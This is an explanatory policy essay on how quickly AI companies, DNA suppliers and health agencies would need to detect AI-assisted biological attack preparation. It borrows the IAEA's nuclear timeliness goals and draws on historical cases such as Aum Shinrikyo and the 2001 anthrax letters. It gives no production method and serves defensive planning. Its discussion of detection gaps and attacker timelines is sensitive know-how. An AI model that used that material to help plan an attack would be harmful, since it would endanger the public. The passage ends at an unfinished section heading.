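# Matching monitoring latency to attack preparation time for AI-assisted biological threats

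## How nuclear safeguards set a deadline for detection

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and checks of records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Inspectors should notice missing material within roughly the time a state would need to turn it into bomb parts, because if they notice much later, the weapon could already be built. The same reasoning might guide the oversight of AI-assisted biological threats, in which someone uses an AI model to help prepare an attack with a disease-causing organism or a toxin. AI companies, firms that sell made-to-order DNA and public health agencies all watch for signs of such preparation, and a regulator has to decide how quickly they must notice it. The nuclear rule is a sensible starting point because the IAEA publishes its numbers and specialists have debated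 them for almost fifty years.

### The objective and its numbers

The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, was founded in 1957 and made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Its work grew after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970, because the treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. IAEA inspectors look for diversion, in which a government takes material out of peaceful use for a bomb or for unknown purposes. Guarding reactors against thieves and terrorists is each country's responsibility and falls under separate rules.

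The model agreement under the treaty sets the aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Deterrence matters because the agency has no enforcement power, as the IAEA (1983) acknowledged in a booklet on the aims and limitations of safeguards. The agency can alert its board of governors, which must report a violation to the UN Security Council. A government that expects an early alarm followed by penalties has a reason not to divert material.

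Neither "timely" nor "significant" had a numerical definition. The agency asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which it described at the time as a panel of external consultants, to provide one for each. After several years of work, the panel submitted estimates in 1977 for four quantities: how much missing material should count as significant, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm. The American physicist Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, stresses that the panel offered these as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, not as requirements, and that the agency accepted them on those terms.

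Six years later the IAEA still called the figures provisional and acknowledged that choosing them involved policy as well as physics. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, still found a wide range of opinion on what timeliness meant, how much of it safeguards needed, and whether the effort would do more good if directed at detecting smaller diversions.

The relevant threshold is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, though people often misread them as the minimum a bomb needs. Moore (2025) corrects that reading in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on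 different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure, which makes any change politically charged because the agency is chronically short of money. So even this seemingly technical threshold partly reflects what member states will pay for.

Detection probability is the chance that a check raises an alarm when the forbidden act has occurred. The 2001 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2002) put the "high" level at 90% and the "low" level at 20%. False alarm probability is the chance that a check raises an alarm when nothing forbidden has occurred, and the agency usually kept it at 5% or less. Inspectors follow up each anomaly before anyone accuses a state, so false accusations are far rarer than false alarms.

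The choice between 90% and 20% makes a large difference to the work. For a store of N similar containers, the IAEA (2022), in the current edition of the glossary, gives this basic formula for the number that inspectors should test:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here β is the chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to tamper with to collect the amount of concern. In a hypothetical store of 100 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, D is 8. If measurements are perfect, inspectors need to test 26 containers for a 90% chance of catching the diversion, but only 3 for a 20% chance.

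A deadline therefore means little without a probability of meeting it. Suppose inspectors come every month and each visit has an independent 20% chance of catching a diversion that has already happened. They would need eleven visits, most of a year, to raise their overall chance above 90%. Even that assumes the evidence remains detectable. When inspectors look for traces of an event, the IAEA calculates their chance of detecting it from how often they look and how long the traces last. These calculations cover only the counting and measuring of material. In 1983 the IAEA knew of no method for calculating the overall detection probability at a plant that also relied on cameras and seals.

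### Conversion times and timeliness goals

Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn nuclear material into metal weapon components. Detection time, as the IAEA defined it in 2001, is the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and it should roughly match the conversion time. A timeliness goal is the target detection time that the agency adopts for a class of material, and inspectors plan the frequency of their visits around it. The 2001 figures, side by side, are these:

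| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The match is looser than the rule suggests. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the slowest estimate, so a state working at the fast end of the range could finish well before the deadline. For metal, the goal is three or four times as long as the estimates. A state could divert metal the day after an inspection and finish making its components more than two weeks before the one-month deadline. Cochran called this gap puzzling and also objected that goals this long leave no time to act on an alarm.

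This is partly because the IAEA never promised that detection times would equal conversion times. On the panel's advice, it set detection times of "the same order of magnitude" as conversion times, by which it meant a factor of one to three. In 1983 its goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were two to three weeks. The later goal of one month is just within that factor if conversion takes ten days, but not if it takes seven.

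To account fully for its material, a plant has to stop, clean out its equipment and, ideally, convert whatever is in the pipes into a form that people can measure accurately. That often takes longer than seven to ten days. The IAEA pointed out that a plant taking stock every seven to ten days would produce nothing. In practice, a plant could manage at most four full inventories a year, and most operators would accept only one or two.

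The agency filled the gaps with less disruptive checks. It sealed material that nobody was using, put cameras on storage ponds, took frequent partial inventories and, at some larger plants, kept inspectors on site continuously. A regulator who copies the rule will face the same trade-off, because a conclusive check is usually too disruptive to run as often as the deadline requires, and more frequent checks are less conclusive.

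Short deadlines also help only against abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a whole significant quantity at once. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts over many months until it has enough for a bomb. Inspectors have to distinguish these small losses from measurement error, and more frequent visits do not solve that problem.

### The cautious assumption behind the figures

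The IAEA estimates that a state could make the core of a nuclear weapon in seven to ten days. The estimate is so short because it covers only this step and assumes that the state has already done nearly everything else. The IAEA assumes that all the facilities for converting the material exist, possibly in secret, and that the state has tested its processes, for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute material. It also assumes that the state has built, assembled and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon.

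Some historical evidence supports the figure. Cochran concluded from the shipping dates for the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium components in nine days or less, with the non-nuclear parts already built and tested. This is one case, from a programme with enormous resources, but it is based on records of actual work. The table's estimate excludes the time needed to transport the material to the workshop and assemble the device, so a usable weapon would take somewhat longer than the table implies.

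Inspectors can apply this assumption without knowing what a state is hiding. Under the *Safeguards Criteria*, the standard inspection requirements that the agency wrote between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA assumes that nobody can rule out the necessary capabilities in any state. The drawback is that it treats a country with little industry as though it might have a secret bomb workshop. By 2001, however, the agency could accept longer detection times in a state where it had concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities existed.

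### From a fixed limit to a path for each state

That exception later became the general approach. In the early 1990s inspectors learned that some states, including Iraq, had run nuclear programmes at undeclared sites, where no inspection schedule for declared plants would have helped. The agency began to look at each state as a whole. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency's director general reported that 53 states had a tailored "state-level approach", with more to follow, and argued that the method let inspectors concentrate on technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities".

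To build such an approach, analysts work out the plausible acquisition paths, which are sequences of steps by which an actor could obtain what a weapon requires. For the IAEA, that means one significant quantity of metal. In one IAEA example, a state diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The analysts consider the state's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation, among other factors, but do not judge whether it intends to follow any path. They then set performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

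The IAEA's definition of detection time changed accordingly. In 2001 it was the longest delay in detection the agency would allow itself. By 2022 it was an estimate of how long inspectors have to notice a given step on an acquisition path, for example the time from the diversion to the end of the path. The 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times, and the agency still relates inspection frequency to timeliness goals, though the glossary no longer lists the three goals in their own entry.

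The newer definition takes account of where on the path a check falls, so a check that is fast enough for an early step may be too slow for a late one. Suppose a path has three steps that last ten, six and two weeks (the durations are arbitrary). Inspectors who can spot the first step as it begins have eighteen weeks before the path ends. They have eight weeks if they can spot only the second step, and two if they can spot only the third.

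Tailoring timeliness goals to each state makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are met. Anyone can compare a published goal of one month with what inspectors do, and Cochran noted that they fall short of it. A state-level approach, however, is an internal document. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington research institute, complained that the agency still required minimum timeliness goals but no longer showed in its annual implementation report whether it had met them. A regulator who wants the flexibility of the 2022 definition would do well to keep published targets, as in the 2001 definition.

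### The quantities a biological version needs

The IAEA could be confident in its method because nuclear material is easy to detect and to measure accurately. When it explained why safeguards had begun with nuclear material, it contrasted that material with conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria. Biology has no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium and no inventory that an inspector can balance. A biological version of the rule has to use three lengths of time instead, plus a measure of what AI adds.

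Preparation time runs from a chosen starting event to the point when an attacker could carry out a biological attack. It takes the place of conversion time but covers more of the process, since an attacker may begin with very little of what the attack requires.

Monitoring latency is the time from an observable act to when someone able to respond recognises it as suspicious, not just to when it is recorded. In the 1980s, cameras over spent-fuel ponds took pictures at short intervals, but inspectors examined the film only every two to three months, so a recorded removal of fuel could have gone unnoticed for that long.

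Response time is the time from that recognition to an intervention that stops the preparation. The nuclear timeliness goals contain no allowance for it.

Uplift is what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do with other available resources, such as textbooks and search engines. It may shorten preparation time. It may also enable people to succeed who would otherwise have failed however long they worked, an effect that is missed if uplift is measured only as time saved.

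The three times fit together in one condition. If the first observable act comes some time after the start, monitoring is fast enough only when

time until the observable act + monitoring latency + response time < preparation time

In another example with arbitrary numbers, preparation lasts 20 weeks and the first observable act occurs in week 8. With a monitoring latency of 5 weeks and a response time of 4, the intervention comes in week 17, three weeks before the attack is possible. If help from an AI model cut preparation to 15 weeks and the observable act still occurred in week 8, the intervention would come two weeks too late.

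## Choosing what starts and stops the clock in biology

Preparation time can't be measured until someone decides where it begins and ends. In nuclear safeguards, the clock starts when a state diverts material and stops when the state could have finished the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA applies its full procedures only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, which excludes uranium in mines and ore-processing plants. A regulator who wants a biological version has to choose both the start and the end of the clock without a material that makes the choice obvious.

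### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The reasoning about time in nuclear safeguards applies well to biology, but the material accounting mostly does not. One reason is that bacteria and viruses, unlike plutonium, can multiply from a small sample into a large one, so biology has no natural significant quantity. Toxins are a partial exception because they are chemicals and do not reproduce, though the organisms that make them do. At a state's request, the IAEA can exempt gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium used in measuring instruments, but a similar exemption for a dangerous virus would make no sense.

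Biology also has no declared inventory that inspectors could check against what is present. In a state under full safeguards, IAEA inspectors try to detect diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Governments make no comparable declaration of their microbes, which live in hospitals, farms and soil as well as in laboratories, so biological monitors can only search for undeclared activity.

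The same biological work can serve medicine or weapons, a problem known as dual use. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that weapons work and ordinary research often need the same materials and technology, which makes misuse hard to tell from useful innovation. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but few organisations have a peaceful reason to handle separated plutonium, while a great many laboratories have a peaceful reason to grow pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore sets its limits by purpose, prohibiting biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but to apply this rule they would have to judge a laboratory's reasons for holding its materials.

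Finally, IAEA inspectors watch for one kind of adversary, a government. A biological attacker may be a government, a small group or one person.

### A treaty without inspectors

The convention came into force in 1975. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, but the convention has no counterpart to the IAEA to carry out routine inspections.

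Governments tried to change this in the 1990s by negotiating a verification protocol. Under a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which conducted the talks, each member would have sent a declaration to a future organisation within about 60 days of the protocol taking effect, but the provision was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and the talks stopped. Both objections stem from dual use, because the more closely weapons work resembles vaccine research, the more legitimate work an inspector has to examine to rule out a weapons programme.

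The convention has a support unit rather than an inspectorate. The unit began with three staff and gained a fourth, temporary post in 2023. Members also report on their biological activities as a confidence-building measure. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes complete reporting as an "ultimate objective" and states that these reports should not substitute for verification.

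That working group, which the members set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention, decides by consensus. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of CBW Events' daily reports on the talks. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But delegations can withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the wording on legally binding measures. Export controls are another deep dispute, according to *Risky Business*, the blog of NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right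 to refuse a transfer.

Even if every delegation agreed, the result would be another working group to develop verification measures. In August, delegates provisionally agreed on the subjects it would discuss, which, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, would include prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would report to the review conference expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner, so treaty inspections before the 2030s look unlikely. Under the same draft, the methods should provide credible evidence in a "timely" fashion, but the draft gives no figure for "timely". The IAEA had no figure either until its advisers supplied estimates in 1977.

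The working group's tenth session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report before the 2027 review conference. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

In a separate proposal, President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan with the speech. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits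 and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

A regulator setting a monitoring interval now should assume that no treaty inspector will raise the alarm. The warning will have to come from an AI company, a supplier, a laboratory or a health agency, which see different parts of an attacker's preparation.

### Three possible starting events

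Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The trigger that starts the clock could be the first suspicious use of an AI model, the first attempt to obtain controlled material (anything a person needs permission to buy or hold), or the release itself.

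The choice of starting event does not alter the attacker's schedule. It determines how much of that schedule the monitor can use, and how good the evidence is at the start. Suppose an attacker first puts a suspicious question to an AI model in week 0, first tries to obtain controlled material in week 12, and releases the agent in week 20, as soon as the attack is possible. Suppose also that ten such attackers are among a million people who ask the model about biology, and that the same ten are among 2,000 people who try to obtain controlled material. A check with a 90% detection probability and a 1% false alarm probability would give these results (all the numbers are arbitrary):

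| Starting event | Time left to notice and respond | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious use of an AI model | 20 weeks | 9 | About 10,000 |
| First attempt to obtain controlled material | 8 weeks | 9 | About 20 |
| Release | None | Too late to prevent the attack | Not applicable |

A small team could properly investigate about 30 people but not 10,000, at least not quickly. Much of the extra time from the early start would be spent sorting out false alarms, so the advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

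Starting the clock at the first suspicious use of an AI model still has advantages. The developer may already have a dated record of the conversation. The user may not have obtained anything yet, so a mild step, such as asking about the purpose of the work or closing the account, could be enough. But the only evidence is what the user typed, and a student or vaccine researcher might have typed the same words. The event also never occurs if the attacker plans without AI, and the developer cannot see it if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

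The start also depends on what the company counts as suspicious. If it raises the threshold, the clock starts later and preparation time appears to shrink, even though attackers are behaving as before. Regulators can compare two companies' figures only if both use the same definition.

An attempt to obtain controlled material is stronger evidence because it is a physical act, usually with a named buyer and a written rule about who may have the item. If the buyer has broken the rule, the authorities can act without first proving that an attack was planned. Waiting for such an attempt resembles the IAEA's decision to begin full safeguards some way downstream of the mine, where fewer people handle the material and each transfer matters more. However, the wait uses up 12 of the 20 weeks in the example. Rules also differ between countries, and someone who already has permission to hold the material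 may never need to obtain it.

A clock that starts at release covers every attacker, including those who never used an AI model or bought anything. But preparation is over by then, and health workers can only limit the harm by treating patients and slowing the spread. The release may also go unnoticed until people fall ill, and an outbreak can have a natural or accidental cause. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that people still debate whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory incident. An outbreak is clear evidence of harm, but it may be weaker evidence of intent than a suspicious purchase.

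Of the three events, the attempt to obtain controlled material is the best start for a deadline that ends in action against a person, because it comes before the harm and gives investigators evidence beyond what the person has said. Suspicious use of an AI model suits an earlier deadline, by which the company must have reviewed that use more closely. Release needs a separate clock, which health agencies set by how fast a disease spreads.

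It is safer for the regulator to stop the clock when an attack becomes possible than when the attack happens. Otherwise, preparation time would include any time an attacker was ready but chose to wait, and nobody can know in advance how long that would be.

### A path in five stages

Acquisition path analysis, the IAEA's method of identifying routes to a weapon, can help a regulator put these events in order. Published accounts divide the biological path into different numbers of stages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with three links: an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. Chan and colleagues trace a longer sequence that begins with gathering information. Five stages are enough to set a deadline: intent, planning, acquisition, production and release. Publishing more detail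 would probably help attackers more than regulators.

For each stage, the analyst asks who might observe something and how long after that observation an attack would become possible. An AI company might notice planning, for instance, while a supplier is better placed to notice acquisition. Each organisation therefore has its own time limit, and all the limits that concern prevention end when an attack becomes possible.

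Unlike the nuclear version, the biological version has to include intent. Otherwise almost every well-equipped laboratory would be a suspect, since purpose may be the only difference between a weapons project and a vaccine project. But the clock cannot start when a person forms an intention, because that can happen without leaving any trace. Analysts have to infer intent from the later stages.

Routes to a biological attack are also more varied than routes to a nuclear weapon, and they change as tools improve, so an analyst cannot be sure of having thought of them all. Only a few routes to a nuclear weapon are physically possible, and in practice they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

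Adding up the stages can give the wrong total as well. Suppose, again with arbitrary durations, that planning takes eight weeks and acquisition and production take six each. If the stages follow one another, preparation takes 20 weeks. If the attacker starts acquiring materials halfway through planning, it takes 16. Failed attempts would lengthen the total, but a regulator who counts on them is relying on luck. A regulator who assumes a competent adversary, as the IAEA does, would favour the 16-week figure.

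### How the choice depends on the attacker

A person acting alone usually has to get both knowledge and materials from others, and each request gives someone a chance to notice. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help lone actors mainly with information and troubleshooting, while limited expertise and the physical work continue to hold them back. For this kind of attacker, both of the earlier starting events are likely to occur, possibly with a useful gap between them.

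Organised groups can pool skills and facilities. They can shorten preparation by working on several stages at once, but more people then know about the plan and might report it. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass checks on identity and authorisation. An insider may never make a suspicious purchase, so a deadline that starts with one offers little protection against insiders.

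The method works least well for state programmes. A government can use its own laboratories, scientists and stocks, so it may never ask a company's AI model a suspicious question or place an unusual order. It can do much of the work under cover of legitimate research, then wait for years with only the last step left. If the regulator followed the IAEA's cautious assumption that everything else is ready, preparation time would be only the length of that last step, which is probably too short for any practical monitoring interval. Assuming instead that the state was starting from nothing would allow a comfortable interval, but that interval could be far too long.

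Even a release may not expose a state's weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, yet according to the Belfer Center, the Soviet programme to produce smallpox weapons came to light only in the 1990s. With states, it is more useful to find out whether a programme exists, through declarations, visits and intelligence work over many years. The Belfer Center attributes most capable states' restraint to fear of condemnation and of the disease spreading back to them.

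Regulators should set the monitoring interval for AI companies and suppliers to suit the threat from individuals and small groups. These attackers generally have more left to do before they can attack than a state does, and they are more likely to need something from a company that could notice them.

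## Estimating preparation time from the public record

No agency publishes a biological equivalent of the IAEA's conversion times, so a regulator has to estimate preparation time from a handful of past programmes and from experts. In the documented cases, preparation took anywhere from days to decades, partly because the attackers differed and partly because nobody knows exactly when most of the preparations began. A regulator can therefore defend a range, with a reason for each end, but not one specific figure.

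### Five calendars

In September and October 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. A small group within a much larger commune ran the plot. They hoped to keep voters at home during a county election that November, which suggests that preparation took months rather than years. Health officials noticed the outbreak at once but blamed restaurant staff. Investigators established the real cause about a year later, after Rajneesh had accused former aides.

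Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, had far more money and people. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, its leader ordered a biological weapon after the cult's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. Within months, members were releasing their product in and around Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase. Fearing a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities and did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. It carried out more biological attacks in 1993, still without casualties. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, though roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. The programme ended after the cult killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with a nerve agent, a chemical weapon.

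The police could have discovered Aum's biological work much earlier. In 1993, neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. The monitoring latency was therefore well over a year.

The first letters in the 2001 anthrax attacks were postmarked 18 September, and doctors in Florida diagnosed the first victim on 4 October, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Letters to two senators were postmarked 9 October. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested that conclusion.

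Investigators spent 600,000 hours on the 2001 anthrax case without establishing how long the preparation took. Bruce Ivins made unusual after-hours visits to his laboratory shortly before the attacks, but nobody reported seeing him prepare the material, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). Experts gave the National Research Council's panel estimates ranging from two days to several months, the Associated Press (2011) reported. The panel found "no scientific basis" for accurately estimating either the time or the skill required. Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger* contrasts that finding with the Justice Department's belief that the attacker must have had significant technical skill.

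State programmes lasted much longer. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet government decided to build a large programme based on new biotechnology around November 1969, when the United States ended its own. It then ran the programme secretly for more than fifteen years, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention (NTI, *Russia Biological Overview*). The programme's full extent emerged only in the 1990s.

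Iraq began its programme in 1974, according to the chronology in The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*. It may have suspended the military part between 1979 and 1985, and in 1984 it imprisoned four senior managers for making too little progress. By the Gulf War in early 1991, it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

More than four years of UN inspections after the war raised strong suspicions but revealed little of substance, according to Taylor's *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. Iraq concealed the program completely until inspectors confronted it with evidence in early 1995, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. The British Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* states that on 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but did not admit putting them into weapons. The turning point came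 in August, when General Hussein Kamal defected and inspectors obtained a large cache of documents. The inspectors reported to the United Nations (1995) that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations. According to another report to the United Nations (1999), they still could not verify that Iraq's account was complete.

| Case | Preparation, as far as anyone can date it | When outsiders recognised it |
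|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee group | Probably months | About a year after the attack |
| Aum Shinrikyo | No working biological weapon after five years | After the 1995 subway attack |
| Anthrax letters | Two days to several months | 16 days after the first postmark |
| Soviet Union | Years to decades | About two decades after the 1969 decision |
| Iraq | 5 to 16 years | 21 years after the start |

### Why an average would mislead

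Averaging these durations would be a mistake because they measure different things. Aum's attempt failed after five years, so success would have taken longer, if it had come at all. Statisticians call a duration like this censored. Counting it as five years would make preparation look too quick. Leaving it out would be worse, because only successful attempts would remain.

The estimate depends just as much on the starting point. Iraq took about 16 years counting from 1974, but only about five counting from 1985, when military work may have resumed. For the anthrax letters, the estimates of two days to several months cover only the preparation of the material, not the years a professional scientist would have spent learning to work with it.

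The definition of success is also disputed. Iraq filled munitions with biological agents, yet Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, credits only the United States and the Soviet Union with producing working biological weapons. The Rajneeshees did not need a military weapon for their attack. A regulator concerned with small groups should therefore give little weight to the time a state needed to arm its missiles.

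### Does the need for skill keep preparation slow?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is the best-known proponent of the view that preparation is slow. She argues that people misjudge biological weapons because they expect scarce material to be the barrier, as it is for nuclear weapons. When they find that most biological materials and equipment are on sale, they conclude that the weapons must be easy to make. In her view, the real barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down.

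Her main evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In an essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility staffed by experienced virologists. Even with training from the weapon's designers, they needed five years to learn to produce it. The American programme recruited from leading universities, and its veterans told her they had needed about twenty years to master their work. The programme lasted 27 years, cost an estimated $700 million and produced only a small arsenal.

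The argument also depends on organisation. Making a weapon takes several kinds of expertise, so specialists have to share what they learn, but keeping a programme secret means keeping them apart. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy slows the spread of knowledge in small programmes, including Aum's, as well as in large ones.

The opposing view is that biotechnology has become much easier to buy and use. The Belfer Center reports that the price of made-to-order DNA has fallen from about $4 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) in the early 2000s to $0.10. Commercial laboratories run experiments for clients, and increasing automation means they need fewer skilled staff. An attacker might therefore be able to pay others for some of the skilled work that earlier programmes had to learn to do themselves. The Belfer Center still considers tacit knowledge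 a significant barrier, but "a shrinking one".

Aum's failure fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account well. The cult failed even though the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, another senior member was a doctor, and the group was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered, but attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better.

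Aum also shows how fear of discovery can lengthen preparation. Police arrested its leaders in 1990 while investigating a land fraud and knew nothing of the weapons, yet the cult lost more than a year. Preparation time therefore depends partly on monitoring, because attackers who expect to be noticed have to work more slowly or stop.

If the Justice Department was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the tacit-knowledge argument explains how one person could work so quickly, because he already had the skills. But the argument offers little reassurance about insiders, who may have finished the slow part of the work, learning those skills, years before anyone starts counting preparation time. The Rajneeshees fit the argument least well, since they harmed hundreds of people after what was probably a few months' preparation. The skill an attacker needs depends on the harm intended, and a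 state that wants a reliable military weapon has a much harder task than they did.

The five cases are little help in judging whether cheaper biotechnology shortens preparation, because they all predate most of the fall in prices. Aum had plenty of money and still failed, so lower prices alone would probably not have been enough for it to succeed. Later attempts don't clearly show that lower prices help, either. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes three militants with jihadist links who tried to make a toxin weapon or held material for one, in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. None of them used one. This is weak evidence that the work remains difficult, because terrorists have had little reason to attempt it. Bergen notes that they usually prefer proven methods such as shootings, which take far less skill.

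Tacit knowledge explains the slow pace of past programmes better than the price of equipment does. But it does not set a minimum preparation time for someone who already has the skill, can hire someone who does, or would accept a cruder attack.

### What is missing from the record

Five cases is a small sample. Rosenau (2001), writing just before the anthrax letters in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, considered Aum the only group ever to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Even if all five cases were perfectly dated, they would leave considerable uncertainty about the fastest possible attempt. If past and future attempts are alike, the chance that the next one will be faster than all n on record is 1/(n + 1), or one in six with five cases. The fastest known attempt is therefore not a safe lower limit on preparation time, even if the technology has not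 changed.

Governments have also hidden much of the evidence. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* cites the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that outsiders still do not know what has gone on inside three Russian military sites. Suspicions cannot replace the missing records. The introduction to Bertherat and colleagues' collection cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, 3 only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

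Even the timeline of Aum's biological programme depends heavily on what members remembered. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. Apparently nobody questioned key members in detail about the biological programme until American researchers interviewed them many years later.

Slow attempts are also more likely to be discovered before they succeed. If every attempt had a 5% chance of discovery each month (an arbitrary figure), a three-year attempt would have an 84% chance of being discovered before it was complete, and a three-month attempt would have a 14% chance. Police files would therefore overrepresent slow plots. Investigators would normally learn of a successful fast attack from its victims, but doctors might mistake it for a natural outbreak, as officials did in Oregon.

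Unknown failures distort the record in the other direction. It omits people who gave up early and told nobody, so success looks more common than it is. This affects the estimated chance of success more than the estimated duration. A regulator should keep the two estimates separate, because a low chance of success does not mean that a successful attempt would be slow.

Finally, all five cases predate capable AI models. They can provide a baseline, but any estimate based on them needs to account for the help people can now get from AI.

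### Building a range

Once the start and end of the preparation period are settled, the regulator should describe the attacker's skills and resources. People with relevant experience can then estimate the shortest and longest plausible time that attacker would need for each stage. The regulator can check these estimates against known cases. If the experts' shortest total exceeds the time taken in a comparable case, they need to explain why or lower their estimate.

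Asking about each stage separately matters because overall impressions are unreliable. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he kept finding more things terrorists would need to know, and eventually decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

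This method can also make an attack look harder than it is. An expert who lists the obstacles on one route may forget that an attacker could take another or settle for a less ambitious result. It is worth asking a separate group, in confidence, to look for reasons the shortest estimate is too long. The regulator can then publish the deadline and the type of attacker it assumes, but not the list of stages and shortcuts.

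The range should also show where the experts disagree. If half of them say two weeks and half say six months, a midpoint of about three months matches no expert's estimate. The regulator still has to decide which attacker to plan for, which depends partly on how much risk it is willing to accept.

### The typical attacker or the ready one

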